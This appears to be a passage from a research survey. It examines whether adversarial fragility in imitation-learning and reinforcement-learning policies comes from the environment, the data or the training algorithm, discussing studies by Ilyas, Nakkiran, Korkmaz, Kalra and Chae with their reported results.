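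But the second environment has to differ enough from the first. Earlier work, which assumed that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly, required only that no shaping term other than a constant fits both environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this isn't enough with finite data. They pair the environment where actions have no effect with one where a single action has a very slight effect. This pair meets the earlier condition, but a reward with the wrong sign still makes both experts nearly optimal, so a realistic number of demonstrations may not rule it out. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, a policy trained on the reversed reward scores about 4.8 less than the best policy, on a scale where staying in the good state forever would earn 10.

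They also prove that if two experts act under sufficiently different dynamics, and both are nearly optimal for the learned reward, the reward transfers to any dynamics with limited loss. But the guarantee can require an extremely accurate fit. For the most common model of an expert with some randomness, one factor in the bound is already nearly 500 million at a discount factor of 0.9, if the largest reward equals the weight on randomness. In practice, transfer may be easier. In a grid world with wind, they recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested the learned reward in a south wind and in still air with the actions relabeled. Stronger winds made the experts' dynamics more different, and the reward transferred better.

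Other failures happen even though the demonstrations are good enough. Rewards learned with PPO transferred between the mazes and the ants, so missing information in the demonstrations can't explain the poor transfer with SAC. Żołna and colleagues reached expert performance with the same 100 demonstrations per task on which GAIL failed, but a person had to decide which frames were irrelevant to the task. They concede that finding such frames may be impossible if the distracting features change during a task.

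## Whether sensitive directions in image observations belong to the environment

A policy that acts on images can depend on patterns too faint for a person to see, as well as on visible distractions such as extra blocks. The argument that these faint patterns belong to the environment comes from image classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that ordinary image collections contain features that help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features.

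### Useful features that are easy to disturb

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the most harmful change δ from an allowed set of small changes, so that for some positive γ,

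E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum runs over δ. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

An invented example with two independent measurements shows why training picks up such features. The first measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the first measurement. But shifting the second measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong class reduces its accuracy to 9%, while the same shift in the first measurement reduces the simpler classifier's accuracy to 79%. The second measurement is faint but precise in the data, and training gives it a large weight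 because the loss depends on accuracy and not on sensitivity to shifts.

To test whether real images work this way, Ilyas and colleagues changed the data and kept the training method. They started with a network that resisted small harmful changes to images because it had been trained on them (adversarial training). For each photo in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they adjusted an unrelated photo until the resistant network represented it internally in the same way as the original, then gave it the original's label. The adjusted photos carry the features that the resistant network uses, and little else in them should predict the label. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test photos and kept a good part of its accuracy under worst-case changes. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the photos instead, the new network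 was accurate but had almost no robustness.

Changing only the data removed much of the fragility, so the data is a cause by the interventionist definition. But a different training algorithm produced the resistant network that determined which features to keep. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have found the better data without that algorithm.

In the second experiment, every label looked wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues changed each photo very slightly so that an ordinary network would misclassify it, for example a dog as a cat, and then labeled the photo "cat". A new network trained on these photos classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photos correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when the wrong label depended on the true class, so that all dogs were labeled as cats. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%. The slight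 changes must therefore have contained something that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

This would also explain why a change computed for one network often fools another. Both networks learned from similar data, so they probably learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabeled photos and found that the original changes most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those photos.

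### Fragility that comes from training

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that visible features can leak into the faint changes in the version with random labels. The version in which all dogs become cats rules out leakage as the explanation, because its visible features point to the wrong class.

A more serious objection is that some sensitive directions have nothing to do with useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for small changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. These changes made a newly trained network give the intended wrong answer 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes found by the standard method. A new network trained on photos altered this way, and labeled with the intended wrong answers, classified 2.5% of real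 photos correctly, compared with 23.7% when the changes came from the standard method. The original eleven networks had the same data, architecture and training method, so these directions came from randomness in a single training run.

Nakkiran also built a data set without any fragile features. Its images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a network was trained until it fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its output on almost every test image, because its decision boundary had bent around the mislabeled images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, and the failure also doesn't occur without the wrong labels. Changing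 either the algorithm or the data can therefore prevent the failure, as with the red mats in the training kitchen.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that both kinds of sensitive direction exist. They said they had never meant to claim that the data set is the only cause, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the useful but fragile features. They claimed that fixing the accidents of training will not remove the fragility as long as those features remain in the data.

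*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. Li and colleagues trained networks on data sets containing only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three learned without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy after training on the original images. The lowest score across the four methods on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features taken from a classifier are therefore much less useful to a network that isn't learning to classify.

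Harmful changes also transferred well among three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that had learned in different ways. For classifiers, then, the training objective seems to matter more than the architecture. Li and colleagues also found that data sets with only robust features gave little protection under a stronger test than the original, which weakens the evidence from the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

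A more recent explanation, from Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, places the cause inside the network. It starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Suppose the direction for "ball" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 80 unrelated features. An ordinary image activates few of the 80, so the interference is too small to matter. But an image that contains nothing like a ball still adds 80 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.8 to "ball" if it activates each of the 80 features by 0.2.

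Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features makes a network vulnerable, using a small network that has to store 100 features in 20 units. When each feature occurs rarely, the network stores more of them in the same space, so they overlap more, and its vulnerability generally rises. Adversarial training reduces the overlap. This mechanism depends on both the data, which determines how rare the features are, and the network, which has a limited number of units. In a full-size image classifier, they could show only that more robust networks seem to have less overlap, because nobody knows how to change the overlap directly.

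### Carrying a direction from one game to another

Korkmaz took up the idea of non-robust features in the 2022 study of Atari policies. These policies learned from the game's reward rather than from demonstrations, using double deep Q-learning (DDQN). In DDQN, a network estimates the future reward of each joystick action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

Korkmaz takes one image from one episode and searches for a small change that would make the policy choose a different action. Korkmaz then keeps the direction of that change, scales it to a set length and adds it to every image of a new episode. The new episode can use the same game, a different game with a policy trained for it, or a policy trained by another algorithm. As a control, Korkmaz adds random noise of the same length instead, which is short enough that the noise does little harm.

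The result is an impact score,

impact = (S_clean − S_changed) / (S_clean − S_worst)

where S_clean is the policy's normal score, S_changed is its score with the altered images and S_worst is the score from choosing the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means that the policy does as badly as it possibly could. If a policy normally scores 1,000 and the worst possible play scores 0, a change that lowers the score to 250 has an impact of 0.75.

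Korkmaz used two search methods. One, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works, and the other looks for a small change that also alters few pixels. The table shows the impact on ordinarily trained policies in each game.

| Game played | Direction from same game, sparse | Direction from same game, Carlini-Wagner | Direction from another game, sparse | Direction from another game, Carlini-Wagner | Noise |
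| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

With the sparse method, a direction found in a single image did far more harm than noise in all six games, even when it came from another game. In JamesBond, a fixed direction also did more harm than new directions computed for each image, which had an impact of only 0.098. The new directions pushed the policy toward a different action each time, while the fixed direction kept pushing it toward the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough over obstacles.

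Korkmaz then applied directions from ordinarily trained policies to policies trained with SA-DDQN, a form of adversarial training for DDQN.

| Game played by the adversarially trained policy | Direction from same game | Direction from another game | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadRunner | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
| BankHeist | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |

Training meant to remove policies' sensitivity to certain directions in image observations still left them vulnerable to directions computed for other policies. Korkmaz concluded that the directions are "a part of the learning environment" and do not depend on the state, the game, the training algorithm or the architecture.

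### What the transfer can show about the cause

Transfer between algorithms is better evidence that sensitive directions belong to the environment than transfer between games. When a direction carries over to a policy trained by another algorithm in the same game, the shared weakness may well come from the game, because the game stayed the same while the algorithm changed. When a direction carries over to another game under the same algorithm, the likely sources of the weakness are what stayed the same, including the network and the training method.

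The environment could still be responsible. All six games come from the same console and reach the network in the same image format, so they may share image statistics that produce similar sensitive directions. But the policies also share a convolutional network design, which may respond strongly to certain patterns in any game. The transfer between games fits both explanations equally well.

The transfer within a game is better evidence, but the algorithms were closely related. SA-DDQN is DDQN with an added penalty, which applies when a small change to the image could make the policy prefer another action. Both methods estimate future reward in the same way, from the same kind of experience. Li and colleagues found that harmful changes transfer poorly between different ways of learning, which suggests that a less similar method could give a different result.

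Korkmaz's test of architecture was even narrower. It compared four versions of DDQN that differed in one feature of the architecture (whether the network estimates the value of a state separately from the value of each action) and one feature of training (whether it replays surprising experiences more often). In all four versions, a direction from the same game had an impact of 1.0 and a direction from another game had an impact of at least 0.966.

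That test also used only Pong, where almost any systematic change ruins the policy's play. A Pong player who misses every ball loses by the maximum of 21 points, so many different weaknesses give the same impact score, 1.0. Such a score shows that a direction is harmful but is poor evidence that two policies are sensitive for the same reason.

The results also depend on the search method. The average impact across games was 0.75 with the sparse method and 0.38 with the Carlini-Wagner method. With the Carlini-Wagner method, directions from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. In CrazyClimber, the clearest case, a direction from the game itself had an impact of 0.956, compared with 0.036 for one from another game. Some sensitive directions therefore seem to be shared between games while others are specific to a game or a policy, and the search method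 determines which ones a study finds.

Korkmaz also argues that the directions correspond to real features because they often push the policy toward one particular action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed choices went to the same action, and in JamesBond 35% did. But a proof in the same paper shows why this evidence is ambiguous. A linear policy gives each action a the score w_a · s, where s is the image and w_a is a list of weights, and picks the action with the highest score. Adding enough of an action's weights w_b to every image makes the policy choose b everywhere, as long as the weight lists are not too alike. Adding a random vector of the same length has almost no effect.

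The sensitive direction in this proof is the policy's weight vector. The push toward b would look the same whether those weights track something useful in the game or are an accident of training. Ilyas and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they trained new networks on the altered images and found that the networks learned useful information from them. The Atari study shows that sensitive directions are often shared, but it has no equivalent experiment to show that they carry useful information about the games.

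### Small changes that nobody optimized

The changes do not have to be found by a search. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared Carlini-Wagner changes with simple alterations of the whole image, such as rotating it by 1.4 to 5 degrees or shifting it by one or two pixels. The table shows their effects on ordinarily trained policies.

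| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized (Carlini-Wagner) | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 | 0.928 | 0.567 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.0 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.99 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shifting | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.0 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.589 |

The simple changes did about as much harm as the optimized ones, and clearly more in JamesBond. Most of the simple changes also altered the images less, according to a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity. In JamesBond, changing the brightness moved the image 0.011 from the original, compared with 0.262 for the optimized change.

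Some of these changes are hard to call small, though. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast change multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this turns everything darker than about 115 black. The strength of each change also varied from game to game, so these were not fixed alterations that harmed every policy equally.

Korkmaz calls these directions intrinsic to the environment because finding them requires no knowledge of the policy, but that doesn't explain why the policy fails. The screen in an Atari game never shifts by two pixels, so the policy can't learn from the reward how to respond to such a shift. Many policies would play equally well on the normal screen and respond differently to a shifted one, much as many cloned policies fit the demonstrations with the cup and the bowl. A non-robust feature is a different problem, because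 it does predict something useful during training.

The same study contains strong evidence that the algorithm matters. When Korkmaz varied the brightness offset between 3.1 and 20, an adversarially trained policy failed almost completely, while an ordinarily trained one was barely affected. Blur in BankHeist had the opposite effect, with an impact of 0.003 for SA-DDQN and 0.983 for ordinary training. The impact was 0.985 for RADIAL, another form of adversarial training. Since the game was the same in each comparison, the training method must have determined which changes the policy could tolerate.

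Korkmaz's explanation is that optimized changes mostly add fine detail to an image, while brightness changes affect its broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training, which teaches a policy to resist the first kind of change, may therefore make it more sensitive to the second.

### Mapping the weak spots

A transfer test tries one direction at a time. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead summarizes a policy's sensitivity over all the images it meets in ten episodes. For each image sᵢ, the method computes the gradient gᵢ, which points in the direction that most quickly weakens the policy's preference for its chosen action. It then averages the products of these gradients in a matrix,

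L(S) = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where S is the set of n images. The direction G_S of length 1 that makes GᵀL(S)G as large as possible is the one along which the policy is most sensitive overall. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture of the policy's weak spots.

To compare two sets of images, S and S′, Korkmaz uses the ratio

Λ(S′, S) = G_S′ᵀ L(S) G_S′ / G_Sᵀ L(S) G_S

which lies between 0 and 1. It shows how much of the largest sensitivity on S the main direction from S′ captures. A value of 1 means that the direction from S′ works as well on S as the best one.

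Even two unaltered runs of the same policy do not always share a main sensitive direction. The ratio for such runs was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and only 0.49 in Pong. This supports the suspicion that an impact of 1.0 in Pong is weak evidence of shared directions, because directions from many different sources ruin the policy there even though its main sensitive direction varies from run to run.

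Changing the observations moved the weak spots further. Blurring lowered the ratio to 0.27 in Freeway, 0.10 in BankHeist, 0.25 in RoadRunner and 0.08 in Pong. Brightness and contrast changes had a smaller effect in Freeway, where the ratio stayed at 0.87. The network's weights were the same throughout, so the sensitive directions depend on the images and on the states the policy reaches in response, as well as on the network. The environment therefore plays a role, but these results do not show that another network trained in the same environment would have the same weak spots.

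The results for adversarial training are hard to reconcile with Korkmaz's 2022 conclusion that adversarially trained policies share "the exact same" sensitive directions with ordinary ones. In the 2024 pictures, the weak spots of adversarially trained policies are concentrated in separate places from those of ordinary policies. Their sensitivity also changes more from moment to moment in RoadRunner and Freeway.

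Both sets of measurements can be right, because a direction can remain harmful without being the most harmful one. In RoadRunner, directions from an ordinary policy had an impact of 0.397 on the adversarially trained policy, less than either search method achieved against the ordinary policy. So changing the training algorithm seems to leave part of the weakness in place but change which directions are most harmful. This comparison contradicts the strong claim that the directions are independent of the training algorithm.

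### Newer tests with different learners

Two studies from 2026 test learners that differ more. *ARB4WM* tests Dreamer agents, which learn a model of their environment and use it to train a policy, on Reacher Easy, a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The agents all see the same kind of images. *ARB4WM* computes changes to the images for one agent and applies them unaltered to the others. Harm is one minus the average return over six sizes of change, with return expressed as a share of the maximum of 1,000. Changes computed for a version of Dreamer with a contrastive loss, which trains it to tell matching from non-matching pairs, scored about 0.76, and changes computed for the standard version scored about 0.55.

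These numbers overstate the transfer somewhat, because one of the six sizes is zero and an agent that normally scores below 1,000 loses points even there. Still, the gap between the two sources is hard to explain if the environment alone determines the sensitive directions. Changes aimed at the agent's estimate of future reward, or at the randomness of its actions, transferred best on average, while changes aimed at the consistency of its internal model transferred worst. The apparent overlap between agents therefore depends on how the experimenter searches for sensitive directions, as it did with the two search methods in the Atari study.

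*Off the Rails* (2026) tested four planners that turn camera images into a path for a car, using the same driving benchmark. Changes computed for one planner transferred partly to planners of the same architectural family but hardly at all to planners of a different family. The driving scenes stayed the same while the architecture changed substantially, which is close to the comparison missing from the 2022 study. The result suggests that the shared directions in the Atari games arose in good part because the networks were similar. However, the planners differ in how they generate and score paths as well as in how they process images, so the result doesn't show which part of the design matters.

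Kalra and colleagues found only limited transfer between cloned policies on Lift, a simple task of picking up a block, even though all the policies used the same type of network to process images.

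## Comparing algorithms in the same environment

Two learners in the same environment face the same dynamics, images and accidental correlations. If one policy loses more performance than the other under the same change, the environment alone can't explain the difference. For example, if one policy loses 90 points and the other loses 70, the change of method accounts for the extra 20, but the 70 points that both lose could still come from the environment or from anything else the two learners share.

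### Atari policies trained on reward and on demonstrations

The workshop abstract *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that ordinary reward-trained policies are more robust than both imitation and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) policies when the observations are complex. In *Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning*, another workshop abstract from 2022, Korkmaz also reports that reward-trained policies are more robust than IRL policies in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games. Neither abstract gives the games, the number of demonstrations or the size of the gap in robustness.

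Korkmaz also compared the non-robust features of IRL and reward-trained Atari policies in *The Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), but these three abstracts contain no ranking. The full set of abstracts supports a claim about which kind of policy held up better, but not about how much better or in how many games.

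The ranking is weaker evidence about the cause if the policies also differed in other ways, most obviously in the amount of training data. Korkmaz's survey compares two algorithms by the returns of their policies after the same number of steps in the environment. That works for two reward-trained agents, but an imitation learner that trains on recordings takes no steps of its own. Giving it a million frames of expert play wouldn't match a million steps by a reward-trained agent either, because an expert makes far fewer mistakes than an agent that is still learning.

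The states in those frames matter even if both policies are equally sensitive to a changed image. Suppose the change causes each policy to make five wrong moves per episode. A reward-trained policy has trained from many bad positions and recovers from 90% of its wrong moves, while an imitation policy recovers from 50%. If one failed recovery ends the game, the first policy survives the episode 59% of the time and the second 3% of the time. Judging by the scores alone, the policies would seem to differ greatly in their sensitivity to images, although the whole difference comes from compounding errors.

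When two policies start with different scores, which one looks more fragile can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. For example, if one policy falls from 1,000 points to 600 and another from 400 to 200, the first loses more points (400 against 200) but a smaller share of its score (40% against 50%). The abstracts don't state which measure they use. Network size could also affect the comparison. Gorton and Lewis found more vulnerability where a small network had to store many overlapping features, so a smaller imitation network could be more fragile because of its size alone, whether or not it learned from demonstrations.

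The IRL method that Korkmaz's survey singles out for high-dimensional observations would reduce some of these problems. It learns action values from demonstrations and can then recover a reward from those values. DDQN also learns action values, but from the game's reward, so the two methods could use the same network and differ mainly in their training signal. It is unclear from the abstracts which IRL algorithm was used.

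### Five ways of cloning the same robot tasks

The study by Kalra and colleagues reports numbers, which the Atari abstracts don't, but all five of its methods are forms of behavior cloning. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm picks up a cube (Lift), moves a soda can from a large bin to a smaller one (Can), and fits a square nut over a rod (Square).

Besides plain cloning, implicit cloning and diffusion policies, the study includes LSTM-GMM and VQ-BET. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and outputs a mixture of bell curves over possible actions, so it can represent an expert who sometimes goes left and sometimes right. VQ-BET uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to choose from a learned dictionary of short action sequences.

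Kalra and colleagues attacked each policy by adding one fixed pattern, made for that policy, to every image from the front and wrist cameras. The pattern could change a pixel by at most a sixteenth of its range. They did not alter the robot's readings of its own position. The table shows each policy's success rates without and with its pattern, over 150 episodes each.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
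| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

The reduction of "at least 65%" in the paper's summary is the average over the five methods on Lift, where success fell from 94% to 33%. Implicit cloning lost only 9% of its success on that task. On Can and Square, average success fell by about 98%.

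Kalra and colleagues conclude that implicit cloning, diffusion policies and VQ-BET are more robust than the two older methods. When the patterns are made for the policy itself, this holds only on Lift. No method succeeded more than 5% of the time on the other two tasks under these patterns, and implicit cloning almost never succeeded on those tasks even without them. The Lift results for diffusion and VQ-BET also varied a lot between the three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points.

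Still, the difference on Lift between 69% for implicit cloning and 0% for LSTM-GMM is too large to dismiss, and the environment can't explain it. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the random search for an action protects implicit cloning. But diffusion policies also choose actions partly at random, and their success rate fell by half. For these policies, they suggest that a fixed pattern pushes every step of the noise removal in the same direction. They don't test either explanation.

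Some of the apparent robustness of diffusion policies and implicit cloning may reflect a weaker search for harmful patterns. Each pattern maximizes the training loss of the method it targets. For plain cloning, that loss is the error in the action itself, so raising it directly makes the robot's actions worse. For a diffusion policy, the loss is the error in predicting the noise added to an action, and for implicit cloning it depends on how the expert's action scores against randomly chosen alternatives. A pattern could raise either of these losses without changing the final action much. However, the pattern made for implicit cloning harmed LSTM-GMM on Lift, so the search against implicit cloning did find a harmful pattern.

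The methods differ in more than their losses. Diffusion policies and VQ-BET predict several actions at a time, and Zhang and colleagues showed that executing actions in such chunks can itself limit the growth of errors. Kalra and colleagues used published policies for three of the methods and trained the other two themselves. Because of these differences, the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

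### Patterns that work on other policies

Kalra and colleagues also tested each pattern on separately trained copies of the same method and on the other four methods. As a control, they tested random noise with the same maximum size. A retrained copy differs from the original only in random factors in training, such as its starting weights. The other methods also differ in their loss and in how they produce actions, but they share the task and the type of image network, a ResNet-18.

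On Lift, the patterns' effect depended heavily on the training run. Plain cloning succeeded 7% of the time under the pattern made for that policy and 77% under a pattern made for a retrained copy. Diffusion policies succeeded 97% of the time and VQ-BET 100% under patterns made for retrained copies. These patterns resemble the accidents of a single training run that Nakkiran found in image classifiers.

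The results were different on the harder tasks. The table omits implicit cloning, which hardly ever succeeded on these tasks. The last column gives the lowest success rate under a pattern from any other method, with that method in brackets.

| Task | Policy tested | Random noise | Pattern from a retrained copy | Most harmful pattern from another method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can | Plain cloning | 72% | 2% | 1% (diffusion) |
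| Can | LSTM-GMM | 83% | 48% | 11% (diffusion) |
| Can | Diffusion policy | 99% | 0% | 31% (plain cloning) |
| Can | VQ-BET | 93% | 30% | 50% (diffusion) |
| Square | Plain cloning | 64% | 7% | 4% (diffusion) |
| Square | LSTM-GMM | 41% | 0% | 0% (diffusion) |
| Square | Diffusion policy | 96% | 12% | 87% (VQ-BET) |
| Square | VQ-BET | 68% | 10% | 22% (diffusion) |

Plain cloning on the Can task gives the clearest evidence of a shared cause. A pattern made for a diffusion policy reduced the plain cloned policy's success to 1%, about the same as a pattern made for another plain cloned policy, while random noise had little effect. The two methods use different losses and produce actions differently, but this made no difference to the harm, so the weakness must come from something they share, which could be the environment, the demonstrations or the image network.

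Transfer across the five cloning losses is stronger evidence than transfer between the closely related Atari algorithms in Korkmaz's 2022 study, because the cloning losses differ much more. But it doesn't isolate the environment as the cause. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or similar behavior on the task.

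For diffusion policies on Square, however, a pattern made for a retrained copy lowered success from 96% to 12%, while no pattern made for another method lowered it below 87%. The directions that harm these policies most on that task therefore recur across training runs but depend on the learning method. The pattern made for diffusion policies also made plain cloning fail nearly every time, but diffusion policies still succeeded 93% of the time under the pattern made for plain cloning.

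Among policies that normally succeed at least half the time, patterns made for one method reduced another method's success rate by up to 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square. The Lift figure is misleading as evidence of a shared weakness. It comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11% under a pattern made for implicit cloning, but random noise alone reduced it to 41%. For the other four methods on Lift, no pattern made for a different method lowered success by more than about four percentage points.

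Kalra and colleagues suggest that harder tasks make transfer easier because they leave less room for error. A grip that is a few millimeters off will still lift a cube but may not fit a nut over a rod. If so, the environment would be partly responsible for the fragility, since the same error in the action would do more damage on some tasks than on others. The results for most methods fit this explanation, but the results for diffusion policies don't. Patterns from plain cloning and VQ-BET did far more harm to diffusion policies on Can than on Square, the harder task.

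### Cloning and adversarial imitation under changed dynamics

Adding noise to a robot's movements tests a different kind of robustness and allows a comparison between cloning and a method that learns by practicing in the environment. In one test by Qi and colleagues, the motors execute a noisy version of each action. In another, noise disturbs the state that follows each action, as unexpected drag or friction might. The policies were trained without either kind of noise. The table gives the average returns and the standard deviation of the noise.

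| Task | Method | No noise | Motor noise of 0.2 | State noise of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Cloning | 127 | 117 | 114 |
| Hopper | GAIL | 3506 | 1360 | 616 |
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | −359 | −355 | −426 |
| HalfCheetah | GAIL | 4059 | 2960 | 3506 |
| Walker2d | Cloning | 153 | 144 | 119 |
| Walker2d | GAIL | 3847 | 2626 | 856 |

GAIL still scores much higher than cloning under both kinds of noise, but cloning had already failed without noise. Each method had only four demonstrations per task, thinned to 200 recorded steps in total, and GAIL could make up for the shortage by practicing. The comparison shows that practice helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it shows almost nothing about how noise would affect a competent cloned policy.

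The GAIL rows are more informative about the environment. With the same size of state noise, GAIL lost 14% of its return on HalfCheetah, 78% on Walker2d and 82% on Hopper. One likely reason is that Hopper and Walker2d end an episode when the robot falls, while in HalfCheetah the robot can stumble and keep running.

Qi and colleagues' method, IMPLANT, keeps both the policy and the reward that GAIL has learned. At each step on Hopper, it simulates 50 steps ahead for each of 20 possible actions, then executes the action with the highest predicted return. The simulations use the training dynamics, which don't include the motor noise added in testing. With a motor noise of 0.1, IMPLANT scored 3209 on Hopper, compared with 2572 for GAIL alone. With a noise of 0.5, it no longer had an advantage.

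IMPLANT did much better against a spurious feature. Qi and colleagues added a signal to the observation that switched on during training whenever the robot moved fast, then turned it off for the test. GAIL's return on Hopper fell to 1733, while IMPLANT scored 3642, as much as it did without the signal. Both used the same learned policy and reward, so neither the demonstrations nor the training loss can explain the gap. The gap comes from how the robot chooses its actions at test time and from having a simulator available then.

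*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han et al., 2022) avoids a shortage of data by using 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps from each expert. One expert had learned to move at 50% of normal gravity and the other at 150%, and all the methods trained on demonstrations from both. GAIL and its variants could also practice at those two settings. The table gives average returns over 21 gravity settings from 50% to 150% of normal.

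| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 1130 | 971 | 1300 | 2334 |
| GAIL with one discriminator | 1798 | 3287 | 3689 | 3614 |
| OMME | 2020 | 4467 | 3854 | 3788 |
| RIME | 2887 | 4577 | 4269 | 4402 |

Cloning came last on every task, so a lack of demonstrations was not the only problem in the earlier comparison. But the averages include the two training settings as well as the 19 new ones, so a low average could mean that a policy performed poorly only at new gravity settings or that it performed poorly at every setting.

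A second experiment added an expert at normal gravity. GAIL's average rose on all four tasks, including from 1798 to 2905 on Hopper. Cloning's average rose on HalfCheetah but fell on the other three tasks, including from 1130 to 799 on Hopper. The experts probably acted differently in the same state because each had adapted to its own gravity, which the policy can't observe directly. A cloned policy that averages their actions may match none of them. GAIL is trained on the same conflicting actions, but it can learn by trial and error which compromise keeps the robot upright.

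The benefit of adding demonstrations therefore depended on the method, and GAIL's advantage again involved both a different loss and access to the environment. Chae and colleagues have some evidence that access matters by itself. A learner that received demonstrations from several settings but practiced only in the normal one became more robust than a learner trained entirely in one setting. It was still not robust enough, so they let the learner practice in all the settings.

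The comparison between OMME and RIME isolates the loss much better. Both had the same demonstrations, the same environments and the same amount of practice. A discriminator Dᵢⱼ compares the learner's behavior in environment i with expert j, and log(1 − Dᵢⱼ) is high when the two look different. The learner tries to minimize

OMME: Σᵢ maxⱼ E[log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s, a))]

RIME: Σᵢ E[maxⱼ log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s, a))]

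OMME averages over a whole run and then picks the expert that the learner resembles least. RIME picks that expert separately in every state. Suppose a learner copies the first expert in half of the states and the second in the other half, and the term is −2 for the expert it copies and 0 for the other. Each expert's average is −1, so OMME scores the learner −1. RIME scores it 0, which is worse, because in every state there is an expert the learner doesn't resemble at all. RIME therefore pushes the learner toward actions that suit both experts.

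Moving the maximum inside the average raised the mean return on Hopper from 2020 to 2887 and the return at the worst gravity setting from 1354 to 2332. On Walker2d, the mean rose only from 4467 to 4577. Changing the loss can therefore have a large effect on robustness even with the same data and environment, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

In one case, the gap between cloning and adversarial imitation disappeared. When the experimenters changed the Ant robot's mass instead of gravity and used three experts, cloning scored 4057 and a version of GAIL with a separate discriminator for each environment scored 4055. On Hopper, the same two methods scored 411 and 1526, so a general ranking of the two families would hide the difference between tasks.

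### Language models trained on demonstrations and on reward

Researchers have made a similar comparison in language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the next word or word fragment in demonstrated answers, so it is behavior cloning with log loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones.

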